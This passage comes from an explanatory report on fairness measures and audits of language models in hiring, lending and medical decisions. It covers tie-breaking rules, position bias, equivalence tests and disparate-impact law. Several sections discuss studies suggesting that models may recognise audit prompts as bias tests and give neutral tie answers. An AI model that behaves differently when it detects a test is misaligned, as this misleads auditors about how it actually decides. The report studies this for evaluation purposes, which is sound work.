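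Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. Suppose two equally large groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, and the score is calibrated within each. Suppose also that the gap between the groups' average scores is the same among people who turn out positive as among those who turn out negative. That gap must be about 15 percentage points if the mean squared error is 0.1, but only 1.5 points if it is 0.01. A more accurate score therefore leaves less total unfairness to divide between the criteria.

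The gaps have signs, so even a total of zero can conceal large gaps in opposite directions.

When Elzayn and Goldin tested standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, reducing one gap tended to enlarge another. The total of the gaps also grew when the methods made the score less accurate.

The conflict can disappear when the outcome is an amount. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model knows only whether each one is above or below one half. It predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, but within each half outcomes are unrelated to group. The predictions are then calibrated within groups, and people with the same outcome get the same prediction, although the average outcome is 0.7 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict is unavoidable if group A's share never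 falls as outcomes rise and predictions never differ by more than the outcomes do. The example doesn't meet the second condition, because predictions jump from 0.25 to 0.75 at the midpoint.

For yes-or-no decisions, whether two groups' false positive rates are "approximately equal" depends on how an evaluator compares them. The table uses Chouldechova's equation and assumes that PPV and the false negative rate are the same in both groups:

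| Base rates, A and B | PPV | False negative rate | False positive rates, A and B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 80% | 20% | 20% and 5% | 15 points | 4 |
| 50% and 45% | 80% | 20% | 20% and 16.4% | 3.6 points | 1.2 |
| 50% and 20% | 95% | 5% | 5% and 1.25% | 3.75 points | 4 |

Similar base rates make the groups' false positive rates close in both difference and ratio. Better prediction shrinks only the difference, so one group's rate remains four times the other's. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a general version of this result for scores. The closer a score comes to meeting their three conditions, the closer either its predictions must be to perfect or the groups' base rates must be to equal.

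Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, shows that ratios can remain large under an assumption many models meet. The assumption is that one group's share of the people with a given score grows as the score rises. Two bell curves of equal width with different centres have this property. Camp also assumes that a given score means the same risk in both groups, and that higher scores mean higher risk.

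Under these assumptions, the group with the higher base rate has more positive predictions, a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate at every threshold that puts some people on each side. This result is stronger than Chouldechova's because it rules out equality in either error rate on its own. Camp notes an earlier finding that a calibrated model can equalise one error rate, but essentially only by making some predictions at random.

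Camp also proves that at least one of these must hold, where A is the group with the higher base rate:

- B's false negative rate / A's ≥ A's base rate / B's base rate
- A's false positive rate / B's ≥ (1 − B's base rate) / (1 − A's base rate)

With base rates of 50% and 20%, either the false negative rates differ by a factor of at least 2.5 or the false positive rates differ by a factor of at least 1.6. Some fairness-testing software sets 0.8 to 1.25 as the required range for such ratios. No model that meets Camp's assumptions could pass that test on both error rates for these groups, however accurate it was.

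Camp concludes that error rates are weak evidence of unfairness when groups differ in their distributions of risk. Suppose 500 Black defendants would not reoffend and a model rates 100 of them high risk, which is a false positive rate of 20%. If the police then arrest another 500 Black residents for minor offences, and the model correctly rates them all low risk, the rate falls to 10%. The model then looks fairer even though the police have treated Black residents more harshly.

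The proof applies only when a score means the same thing in both groups, so a gap in error rates can still be informative when it doesn't. In the tests of British police face search, a score probably didn't mean the same thing in both groups.

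## Deciding between equally good candidates

Suppose a man and a woman with identical qualifications apply for one job, and either would do it well. The employer has to reject one good applicant, so one of its two decisions is right and its overall accuracy is 50%. Now suppose this happens with 100 vacancies. If the employer always picks the man, the false negative rate is 0% for men and 100% for women. If it tosses a coin each time, both rates will be about 50%. Overall accuracy is the same under either rule, but the direction of the errors depends entirely on how the employer breaks ties.

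When an employer asks software to pick one of several equally good candidates, the software breaks the tie by some rule, even if nobody chose that rule. The employer could instead accept a tie as the answer, draw lots, choose the first candidate listed, prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged group, or refer the decision to a person.

### Declaring a tie

Two identical applications give no reason to rank one above the other, so "equal" is the most accurate answer. It also satisfies individual fairness, which requires treating people the same when they are alike in the relevant respects. The main objection is that this answer leaves the job vacant, so whoever is hiring needs another rule for choosing between the candidates.

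Language models often declare a tie even when told not to. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study, tested six models on 697 scenarios in hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each scenario had two equally qualified candidates, one from a historically privileged group, usually white men, and the other from a disadvantaged group, such as Black working-class women. The models had to say what was likely to happen and, separately, what should happen. Another model classified each answer by which candidate it favoured, and a person who checked 720 of these labels agreed with 98.8% of them.

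In 255 scenarios, nearly all in hiring and housing, only one candidate could succeed. For these, the question about what should happen ended with the instruction "You must select one candidate". The table shows how often the models treated the candidates equally anyway, and how often they did so once the researchers removed the instruction:

| Model | Equal answers when told to select one | Equal answers without the instruction |
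|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 91% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 33% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4% | 76% |

Adding one sentence to a prompt can therefore determine whether a model reports a tie or breaks it. When an employer adds that sentence to get a usable answer, the model breaks the tie using whatever rule it falls back on.

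The study mainly tested whether models distinguish a prediction from a recommendation. Averaged over the six fields, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave equal answers 79% of the time when asked what should happen, but only 24% when asked what was likely. Its predictions mostly favoured the privileged candidate, in line with documented discrimination. GPT-5.5 gave equal answers to 84% of the questions about what should happen and 98% of those about what was likely. A tie from GPT-5.5 is therefore weaker evidence of a judgement about fairness, because the model almost always gives a tie even when asked only for a prediction.

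### Drawing lots

A lottery fills the job and gives both applicants the same chance. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) base their case for lotteries on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim. A person has a claim to something if fairness requires that they get it, for example because they need it or have earned it. When two people have equal claims to one kidney, a rule that simply gives it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery can't satisfy both claims, but it gives each person a real chance of getting the kidney, which Broome considers the next best thing.

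Broome extends the argument to people who are almost equal. If equal claims deserve equal chances, he argues, a person whose claim is slightly weaker shouldn't have no chance at all. His solution is a weighted lottery:

chance of winning = strength of the person's claim / total strength of all claims

A weighted lottery for a kidney could set each patient's odds according to their chance of survival. If two patients' chances of survival are 51% and 49%, the second has a 49% chance of getting the kidney. If they are 99% and 1%, the second still wins one lottery in 100. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that this result would be very unfair to the patient with the stronger claim.

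Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery. An employer with 20 places to fill could give ten to the ten strongest applicants and fill the other ten by a weighted lottery among the next 20. The top ten would be sure of a place, and no one ranked below 30th could get one.

Few real applicants are identical, so the case for lotteries depends partly on how much a small difference in scores means. Jain and colleagues tested this on Swiss records from 2003, using models to choose the quarter of unemployed people most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. Even without a lottery, only about 63% of the people chosen stayed out of work that long. A partial lottery for half of the places lowered that share by only 0.8 percentage points, and the models' ranking near the cut-off was little better than chance.

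Another version of the lottery uses disagreement between models. The researchers trained 11 models on random halves of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 put in the top quarter. Everyone else entered a lottery weighted by how many models had chosen them. With random forests, the lottery decided about a third of the places, and performance fell by only 0.2 points.

Lotteries matter more when many employers use the same software. If ten employers rank the same two applicants with one model that always breaks ties the same way, one applicant gets ten offers and the other gets none. If each employer draws lots, each applicant has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all ten. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, Jain and colleagues found that giving up about 2% of the benefit from choosing the best candidates could cut the share of people whom every decision-maker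 rejects by more than 20%.

The main objection to a lottery between equally good candidates is that it ignores how they became equal. If one applicant had to overcome discrimination to earn the same qualifications, equal odds do nothing to correct for that. A lottery is also wrong where people aren't competing for something scarce. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice, because a court should judge each defendant's case separately.

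A language model's choice between two equally good candidates is no substitute for a lottery, because even when the model's answers vary at random, the candidates may not have equal chances. An employer who wants a lottery needs to draw lots outside the model.

### Taking the first on the list

Taking the first-listed of two equal applicants is simple, and anyone can check that the employer followed the rule. If the list follows the order of application, the rule is also easier to justify, since many people accept "first come, first served". But the rule can favour one group without mentioning groups, because the order of a list may be related to group membership. For example, people with less free time may apply later, and an alphabetical list favours families whose names begin with A.

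Language models often follow this rule without being told to. In the main test by Bhargava and colleagues, the privileged candidate always came first. The study measures a model's lean only among answers that favour one candidate:

lean = share favouring the privileged candidate − share favouring the disadvantaged one

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lean of +0.61 across all six fields when asked what should happen, which looks like a strong preference for the privileged candidate. Almost all of the answers behind it came from hiring and housing. The researchers then reversed the order of the candidates. In hiring, Sonnet's lean was +0.68 with the privileged candidate first and −0.91 with the disadvantaged candidate first. Two averages separate the effect of background from that of list order:

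effect of background = (lean with privileged first + lean with disadvantaged first) / 2

effect of position = (lean with privileged first − lean with disadvantaged first) / 2

When Sonnet chose between equally qualified applicants, it picked the first one about 90% of the time, a result of +0.80 for position. The remaining preference, for background, was small (−0.11) and favoured the disadvantaged candidate, the opposite of what the first test suggested. Housing showed the same pattern, with −0.16 for background and +0.84 for position.

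The split is approximate because the reversed test used one run per scenario instead of three, and Sonnet may have declined to choose in different scenarios when the order changed. Neither problem is likely to explain such a large effect. All six models favoured the first candidate in hiring, with position effects from +0.42 to +0.80.

Shuffling the list makes most of this habit's effect random. Judging by the two tests, Sonnet would choose the disadvantaged candidate about 56% of the time if each hiring candidate came first half of the time. Shuffling can't remove the effect of background, which was as large as −0.58 in one of the other models. At that level, the disadvantaged candidate would be chosen about 79% of the time.

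### Preferring the member of a disadvantaged group

One argument for favouring the disadvantaged applicant is that equal qualifications don't give people equal chances. If employers usually break ties in favour of men, a rule that breaks them in favour of women offsets a bias that no comparison of qualifications would reveal. The main objection is that a man who loses under this rule loses because he is a man, even though he may have had no advantages himself and the woman who wins may not have been disadvantaged.

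European law allows such preferences within limits. In *Kalanke v Bremen* (1995), the European Court of Justice considered a law that gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women made up less than half of the staff at the job's level. Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glißmann had both applied to become a section manager in Bremen's parks department. The court ruled that automatic priority for women was sex discrimination and went beyond the exception EU law made for measures promoting equal opportunity.

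Two years later, the court accepted a softer rule in *Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997). Hellmut Marschall, a teacher, had lost a promotion to an equally qualified woman. The law in his state also gave women priority where they were under-represented, but not if reasons specific to a male candidate tipped the balance in his favour. The court allowed this provided that the employer assessed every candidate objectively, taking all individual circumstances into account, and used criteria that did not discriminate against women.

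The exception for individual men matters because real candidates are never identical, and it requires the employer to look for differences before using sex to decide. France and Britain had argued that the exception made little difference, because in a normal case the woman would still be chosen. They were right about identical candidates, since neither has special circumstances to consider.

In Britain, Section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 lets an employer favour a candidate with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, in recruitment or promotion. The employer must reasonably think that people with the characteristic are disadvantaged because of it, or that their participation is disproportionately low. Three further conditions apply:

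- The favoured candidate must be as qualified as the other.
- The employer must not have a policy of favouring people with that characteristic.
- The preference must be a proportionate way to overcome the disadvantage or raise participation.

The second condition makes it difficult to automate tie-breaks. An employer whose software broke every tie in favour of women would probably have the kind of policy the Act excludes. Under the European rulings, the software would also need to leave room for an individual assessment. An employer could lawfully use a model to identify a possible tie, but a person would then have to check that the candidates were equally qualified and that a preference was justified in that case.

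Some models already favour the disadvantaged candidate, although nobody may have decided that they should. After Bhargava and colleagues averaged out list order, all six models leaned towards the disadvantaged candidate in hiring. Models sometimes did so even when both candidates could succeed. In education, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended different outcomes for the two candidates in about a quarter of the scenarios, always favouring the disadvantaged one. Bhargava and colleagues treat equal outcomes as the goal but acknowledge that some theories of justice would support this preference. Even someone who accepts those theories has reason to object to a preference that the employer didn't choose and may not know about.

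### Passing the case to a person

Unlike a model with two identical files, a person can look for more information. An interview or a work sample may show that one candidate is better. A named person can also explain the decision and answer for it.

The main objection is that people bring their own biases. In *Marschall*, the European Court of Justice accepted that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women, partly because they expect women to interrupt their careers or work less flexible hours. The court allowed a preference for women for this reason. Field experiments on hiring, in which applicants with white-sounding names received more callbacks, also suggest that people's choices are biased.

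Human inconsistency doesn't spread chances among equally good candidates as reliably as a lottery would. Judges disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, but Jain and colleagues argue that social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on the same groups. The odds of being chosen by a tired recruiter are also unknown, unlike the odds in a lottery.

People may disagree about whether there is a tie. In the Bremen case, managers proposed Kalanke and an arbitrator recommended him, but a conciliation board found the two candidates equally qualified, and Kalanke still insisted that he was better. Whoever decides that two candidates are equal can therefore determine the result before any tie-breaking rule applies. An employer can limit this power by having someone write down the relevant criteria and compare the candidates without knowing which group each belongs to. If that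 person finds no relevant difference, they can still draw lots.

### When a forced choice looks like bias

An audit's result can depend on whether the model may declare a tie. In *Beyond the Name* (September 2026), Chen and Xiao tested nine open-weight models on 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. They wrote 20 basic résumés and varied only a final section about community activities and interests to suggest that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. The hints ranged from explicit to subtle. Every résumé listed English as the only language.

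The models correctly inferred the applicant's background 76% of the time overall and always when the hints were explicit. Yet when they scored résumés one at a time, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

The result was very different when models had to choose between two résumés. When one applicant was Anglo, the other was selected 0.39 times as often. If each comparison had one winner, the Anglo applicant won about 72% of the time. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the gap disappeared.

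Chen and Xiao call the gap an artefact of the forced choice. Their other comparisons partly support this. Models strongly favoured whichever résumé came first and preferred a résumé with the final section to one without it. Against a résumé without the section, applicants from the five backgrounds won between 58.8% and 63.4% of forced choices. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.93, far above 0.39. Résumés whose final section had no ethnic hints won slightly more often than all five, at 64.8%.

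The models may still have had a preference, even though the gap disappeared. A habit of picking the first résumé cancels out if each résumé comes first equally often, so it can't produce a ratio of 0.39 in a balanced test. The remaining causes are the wording of the sections and a weak preference that affects the answer only when the model can't declare a tie. In either case, an employer who forces the model to choose would reject more minority applicants. The ratio may therefore be good evidence of what happens when ties aren't allowed, even though it is poor evidence of how the models rate minority applicants.

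Allowing ties doesn't always remove the gap either. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés written for jobs in Singapore. They also compared each résumé with a version that lacked the personal section, presented every pair in both orders and accepted ties. The models still favoured applicants whose languages, activities and hobbies suggested a Chinese or white man. The result may differ from Chen and Xiao's because these résumés listed different languages, while Chen and Xiao kept languages constant. A model might treat an extra language as a qualification even for a job that doesn't require it.

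### When a tie may hide a preference

A model may also declare a tie because the prompt looks like a test of bias, since two applications that differ only in the names are unusual in real life but common in audits. *Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to be wary of neutral answers. A small Qwen3 model showed almost no gender bias on ambiguous BBQ questions, but on another test it gave the stereotyped sentence of a pair the higher probability 57.5% of the time, where 50% would show no preference.

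Auditors try to get around this problem by disguising the comparison, making the applications differ in more than the name. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. When the appeals differed only in names that suggested race, the median model split the money equally every time. When each appeal also described a different situation, the median model split it equally only 2% of the time, and the average gap between white claimants and others grew from $36 to $121.

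Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. Models may recognise the test and give the answer that looks best, they may have learned to split equally from similar tests in training, or they may be right to treat identical appeals equally. The larger gap in the disguised test doesn't show which explanation is correct, because models give different sums to different situations, and equal splits would become rare even if names had no effect. The $121 average also ignores which group each model favoured, so random variation alone would push it above zero, and more so when the appeals differ. A placebo test could measure this effect by varying the appeals in the same way while using names from only one group, but none of Lukk's seven types of comparison does this.

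Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, published in September, included a placebo. They sent 40,726 requests, most of them about hiring, lending and emergency medical care, to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field, they took 12 applications or patient files and put 40 names on them. The models rated applications one at a time from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four with ties allowed. In a separate session, the researchers showed the models some of the ranking requests and asked what they were for:

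| The four applications in a ranking | Rankings with a tie | Models described it as a fairness or bias test |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names suggesting different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, with a different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different, with names suggesting different races (disguised) | 0% | 2% |
| Different, with names from one group (placebo) | 0% | 5% |

The models declared ties just as reliably when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not specific to race. But the models described the hobby requests as fairness tests equally often, so the study can't show whether they declared ties because the applications were otherwise identical or because they recognised a test. Either way, a ranking that always ends in a tie doesn't show an auditor what the model would do if it had to choose.

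The recognition rates also depend on how the researchers ask. When they offered a list of possible purposes that included a test of fairness, models chose that option for 70% of the disguised rankings and 74% of the placebo ones. The placebo rankings contained no racial contrast, so the list must have suggested the answer.

A disguised comparison rotates the names among the applications. In one ranking, the strongest application has a Black-sounding name and the weakest a white-sounding one, and in other rankings the names change places. Over the whole set, names associated with each race appear equally often at every level of quality and in every position on the list. Quality and list order then cancel out, so any difference in average rank comes from the names or from chance.

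The strength of applications can easily differ between groups by accident. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instructions, one version seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points compared with white applicants. However, a scheduling error had paired the Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, these had an average rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white names. After they corrected for the error, the effect of the new wording was −0.01 points.

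Disguising the test also changes what it measures. Because the four applications differ in quality, the result shows whether a name moves a candidate up or down relative to the others, but not how the model would break an exact tie. To measure that, an auditor has to make the model choose between otherwise identical candidates, repeat the choice with their order reversed, and accept that the model may recognise the test.

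### How small a bias an audit can rule out

Lukk's models slightly favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but slightly penalised some groups when they ranked appeals side by side. This pattern might explain why earlier hiring studies conflict. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for it in hiring, lending and medical care and found no such reversal. They made 36 planned comparisons, one for each combination of three fields, three kinds of decision and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants). None was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

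The result doesn't prove that the models treated everyone alike. They rated Black names higher than white names by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, which may be a real but small preference. Vohra and Ravikiran used two methods to check how large a bias their study could have missed.

The first was to plant disparities of a known size in the medical rankings and see whether their analysis recovered them:

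| Planted disparity (standard deviations) | Disparity recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities. The estimates for the two smaller ones were close to the true values, but their intervals include zero, so an auditor who hadn't planted them couldn't have distinguished them from chance. This matters because the effects in dispute are small.

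The second check was an equivalence test, which determines whether the data rule out a difference larger than a margin the researchers fixed beforehand. An ordinary test determines only whether a difference is distinguishable from zero. Vohra and Ravikiran used the sizes of Lukk's effects as the margins, which were 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. If the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within the margin, the data rule out an effect of that size.

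For hiring ratings, the end of the interval farthest from zero was 0.084 points, just inside the margin. For hiring rankings, it was initially 0.174 places, far outside the margin. The researchers then added 600 groups of four applications for each model, which reduced it to 0.052 places, so a Black-sounding name could lower an applicant by at most about one place in every 19 rankings. This evidence is weaker than a test whose size was fixed in advance, because they commissioned the extra rankings after seeing the first result. In lending and medical care, the smallest effects that the rankings could reliably detect were 0.13 and 0.23 places, so a penalty of the size Lukk reported could have gone unnoticed there.

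The ranking bound also applies only to Black applicants compared with white ones. Its margin comes from the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants, because Lukk found none for Black claimants. The test therefore doesn't rule out a penalty that large for Asian applicants in hiring.

Part of the disagreement may arise because Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in the rankings, while Lukk asked for a strict order. When they reran Lukk's appeals on their five models, both effects went in the direction Lukk had reported, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

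Being first on the list raised an applicant by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender in the rankings was 0.049, though the study was too imprecise to establish that position matters more. The position effect is much weaker than the one Bhargava and colleagues found, probably because most of the applications in these rankings differed in quality, which gave the models a relevant basis for ranking them.

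## Choosing the measure and the model

An evaluator who tests several models for accuracy, direction of errors and robustness will often find that each is best at something different. To choose one, the evaluator needs a rule for combining the scores, and the choice can depend on the rule. Suppose a lender is choosing among three models. The scores are in percentage points, and lower is better. The wrongful-refusal gap is the difference between two groups' false negative rates.

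| Model | Accuracy gap | Wrongful-refusal gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Z | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Five reasonable rules give these results:

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction first (smallest wrongful-refusal gap) | 8 | 2 | 5 | Y |
| Robustness first (lowest flip rate) | 2 | 9 | 4 | X |
| Smallest worst score | 8 | 9 | 5 | Z |
| Smallest total, equal weights | 10 | 13 | 13 | X |
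| Smallest total, double weight on direction | 18 | 15 | 18 | Y |

A lender that puts direction first would accept any number of extra flipped decisions to narrow the refusal gap slightly. It could instead treat refusal gaps within 3 points of the best as tied and use the flip rate to break ties, which would change its choice from Y to Z. Judging models by their worst score prevents a good score from offsetting a bad one, but it ignores the other scores. A model that scored 5 on all three measures would tie with Z, although Z is better on two of them.

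If the lender compares the models by weighted totals, the choice depends on the weights. When the accuracy gap and the flip rate each have a weight of 1, X ranks first if the weight on direction is below 1.5, Y ranks first if it is above 1.5, and Z never ranks first. The lender can't determine from the test results whether that weight should be 1.4 or 1.6.

Totals also treat a point of accuracy gap as equal to a point of flip rate, although the two measure different things. A common remedy is to rescale each measure so that the best model scores 0 and the worst scores 1. X then wins with a total of 1.0, ahead of Y with 1.5 and Z with 1.8. Suppose we add a fourth model with the same two gaps as Z and a higher flip rate of 30. This model is worse than Z, but it stretches the flip-rate scale enough to lower Y's total to 0.75, so Y now beats X.

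The scores are estimates as well. If the lender tests a model on 500 creditworthy people in each group and the model refuses about 20% of them, the margin of error on the difference in refusal rates is about 5 percentage points. If a rule selects Y over Z because of a 3-point difference, that difference may be due to chance.

### What each error costs

Pricing the errors is one way to avoid picking weights by feel. Let p be an applicant's chance of repaying a loan, c_FP the cost of approving someone who defaults, and c_FN the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid. The expected cost of approving the applicant is (1 − p) × c_FP, and the expected cost of refusing is p × c_FN. Approval is therefore the cheaper choice when:

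p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The answer depends on whose costs the lender counts, as these invented figures show:

| Losses included | c_FP | c_FN | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's | $4,000 | $1,000 | 80% |
| Also those of applicants wrongly refused | $4,000 | $4,000 | 50% |
| Also those of borrowers who default | $6,000 | $4,000 | 60% |

If the lender counted only its own losses, it would refuse an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying, but it would approve the same applicant under either of the other two counts.

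In the first loan example in this report, the model wrongly refuses 150 people in group A and 50 in group B, and wrongly approves 50 in group A and 150 in group B. By the same figures, its errors cost the lender $350,000 in group A and $650,000 in group B, so a lender considering only its own losses would worry about group B. But the wrongly refused applicants lose $450,000 in group A and only $150,000 in group B.

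The formula doesn't settle every question of fairness. It gives everyone the same threshold, so groups with different distributions of risk will still have different error rates. Errors may also harm some groups more than others. If people in one group have fewer other lenders to turn to, a wrongful refusal harms them more, and the formula would give that group a lower threshold. People would disagree about whether that is fair or discriminatory. The formula also works only if the model's scores are true probabilities, and the scores from Amsterdam's welfare model probably weren't.

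### Weighting by severity of harm

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, apply weights to whole areas of use. They tested eight language models on 12 datasets and converted each result to a fairness score from 0 to 1. Medicine, law, hiring and mental health have a weight of 3, education, translation and recommendations a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots a weight of 1. The overall score is:

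HALF = 100 × (sum of weight × score) / (sum of weights)

The paper reports that the weights change the ranking substantially. However, its unweighted totals don't match the averages of the scores it lists. Recalculating them gives a much smaller effect for the five highest-scoring models:

| Model | Plain average | Harm-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.6 | 57.9 |
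| o4-mini | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.6 | 47.6 |

The weights change the ranking of these models only by swapping second and third place, but if the most severe areas counted 6 instead of 3, o4-mini would overtake Claude. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are value judgements and advise hospitals, schools and regulators to set their own.

Some of the weighting is accidental. Medicine and mental health each count twice as much as hiring because they have two datasets each and hiring has one, even though all three have the same severity. One of the medical datasets measures how much misleading cues in the question lower a model's accuracy, and doesn't compare groups of patients.

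Each weight also applies to a whole use rather than to one kind of error. The measure for the other medical dataset is an accuracy gap, so a model that sends too many women for tests could get the same score as one that misses their illnesses. Weighting each kind of error by severity would capture that difference, but someone would have to judge how much worse a missed illness is than a needless test.

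### Decision trees for choosing a measure

Some guides turn the choice of measure into a series of questions. The best known is the Fairness Tree in Aequitas, an auditing toolkit first developed at the University of Chicago. A user first decides whether to compare how many people the model selects or how often it is wrong. If errors matter more, the user chooses measures of false positives when the model's decisions punish people and measures of false negatives when they help people.

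The user must also choose whose errors to count. For a punitive decision, the options are:

| People considered | Measure to equalise |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | False positives / group size |
| People the model flags | False positives / people flagged |
| People it should have left alone | False positives / true negatives and false positives |

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about this last choice, and the tree can't settle it. Two agencies could follow the tree honestly and end up with different measures. The tree is useful because an agency has to state its purpose before it sees which measure makes its model look good. But the tree covers only errors and who is selected, so an agency that followed it would never check whether a typing error or a different name changes a decision.

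### Asking the public

Another proposal is to let the public choose the measure. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed people the predictions of pairs of algorithms and asked which was more discriminatory. The researchers then worked out which definition of fairness best fitted each person's answers. Demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions across groups) best fitted most people's answers, both for predicting crime and for predicting skin cancer. Participants prioritized accuracy over equality when the stakes were high.

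A later survey, *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020), tested the trade-off between accuracy and the direction of errors more directly. In it, 502 online workers compared two models for bail decisions, each of which equalised one property at the expense of another. People tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. But no preference was overwhelming, and in each trade-off a sizeable minority strongly favoured the other option.

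These results are some evidence that people care about the direction of errors. They don't support any one measure, since the two studies used different questions and neither found a consensus. Demographic parity may also have done well because it is the easiest property to notice in a list of predictions. The participants were online workers, and most were probably not awaiting a bail decision themselves. People who are subject to a model's decisions may want something different, such as for no model to be used.

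### Several models can be equally good

For many tasks there is no single best model. Given a tolerance ε, such as 1 percentage point, the set of equally good models contains every model h for which:

error rate of h ≤ error rate of the best model + ε

Researchers call this a Rashomon set, a name the statistician Leo Breiman took from Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of a murder.

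Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, used the COMPAS data to find such a set exactly for a simple type of model, a list of up to three "if-then" rules. They compared the most accurate list with the lists whose accuracy was within 1 point of it. For 29% of the people, at least one of these lists gave a different prediction from the best list, but no single list differed from it for more than 11% of the people.

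Models with similar accuracy can also treat groups differently. One of the lists used only criminal records and was 62.5% accurate. Another also used sex and age and was 60.9% accurate. The two gave different predictions for 32.5% of the people, and the second had smaller gaps in both selection rates (0.052 against 0.083) and equal opportunity (0.042 against 0.061). A lender or court might still hesitate to use the second list, because it treats men and women differently by design.

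Among equally accurate models, the developer can pick the fairest without losing accuracy. Whichever model the developer picks, people it refuses could object that another model would have approved them, so this objection gives no reason to prefer a less fair model.

The argument is less clear when "equally good" means that the models' accuracy is within a set tolerance. A lender that gives up one percentage point of accuracy makes one extra mistake in every 100 decisions, and has to judge whether the gain in fairness justifies those mistakes. The evaluator also has to say which kind of fairness to prioritize, because the model with the smallest refusal gap may not have the lowest flip rate.

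### The search for less discriminatory alternatives

American law gives companies a reason to look for fairer models. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. A court considers such a case in three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a practice gives groups jobs, homes or credit at different rates.
2. The company shows that the practice is necessary for its business, for example because its model is the most accurate available.
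3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Emily Black and others to make companies themselves search for models with smaller disparities. If many models are about equally accurate, a company can't easily argue that it needed the one with the large disparity for accuracy.

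Dai and colleagues then measured how much a search could achieve. They started with the best possible model, which gives a positive decision to everyone whose chance p of a positive outcome is above one half. Changing its decision for one of N people lowers its expected accuracy by |2p − 1| / N, which is almost zero when p is close to one half.

Suppose a model approves 58% of the 500 people in group A and 50% of the 500 in group B. The lender reverses 20 approvals in group A and 20 refusals in group B, choosing people whose probability of repaying, p, is between 45% and 55%. Both groups then have an approval rate of 54%. If |2p − 1| averages 0.05 for those 40 people, the model's accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

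A search of this kind removed the whole gap in selection rates on German credit records and American health records while lowering accuracy by less than half a point. On the Adult census records, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than 2 points. Models that Dai and colleagues drew at random from the set were much less fair than the best one. Drawing many and keeping the fairest worked better on the credit data. With a tolerance of 2 points, the fairest 2.5% of random models cut the gap by at least 46%. A developer would need to draw about 40 models, on average, to find one of these.

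These results show how much room there is in principle, because the set contains every possible assignment of yes and no to the people in the data, including many that no ordinary training method would produce. When the aim is equal selection rates, the fairest model reverses the least certain approvals in one group and the least certain refusals in the other. This is the same as giving the groups separate thresholds, which American courts may treat as intentional discrimination. Dai and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about how far a developer may use group membership to reduce a disparity.

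Small differences in accuracy are also hard to verify. On a test with 1,000 people, the margin of error for a model that is 80% accurate is about 2.5 points. A company and its critics could therefore argue indefinitely about whether an alternative that scores half a point lower is really worse.

### When there are fewer places than qualified people

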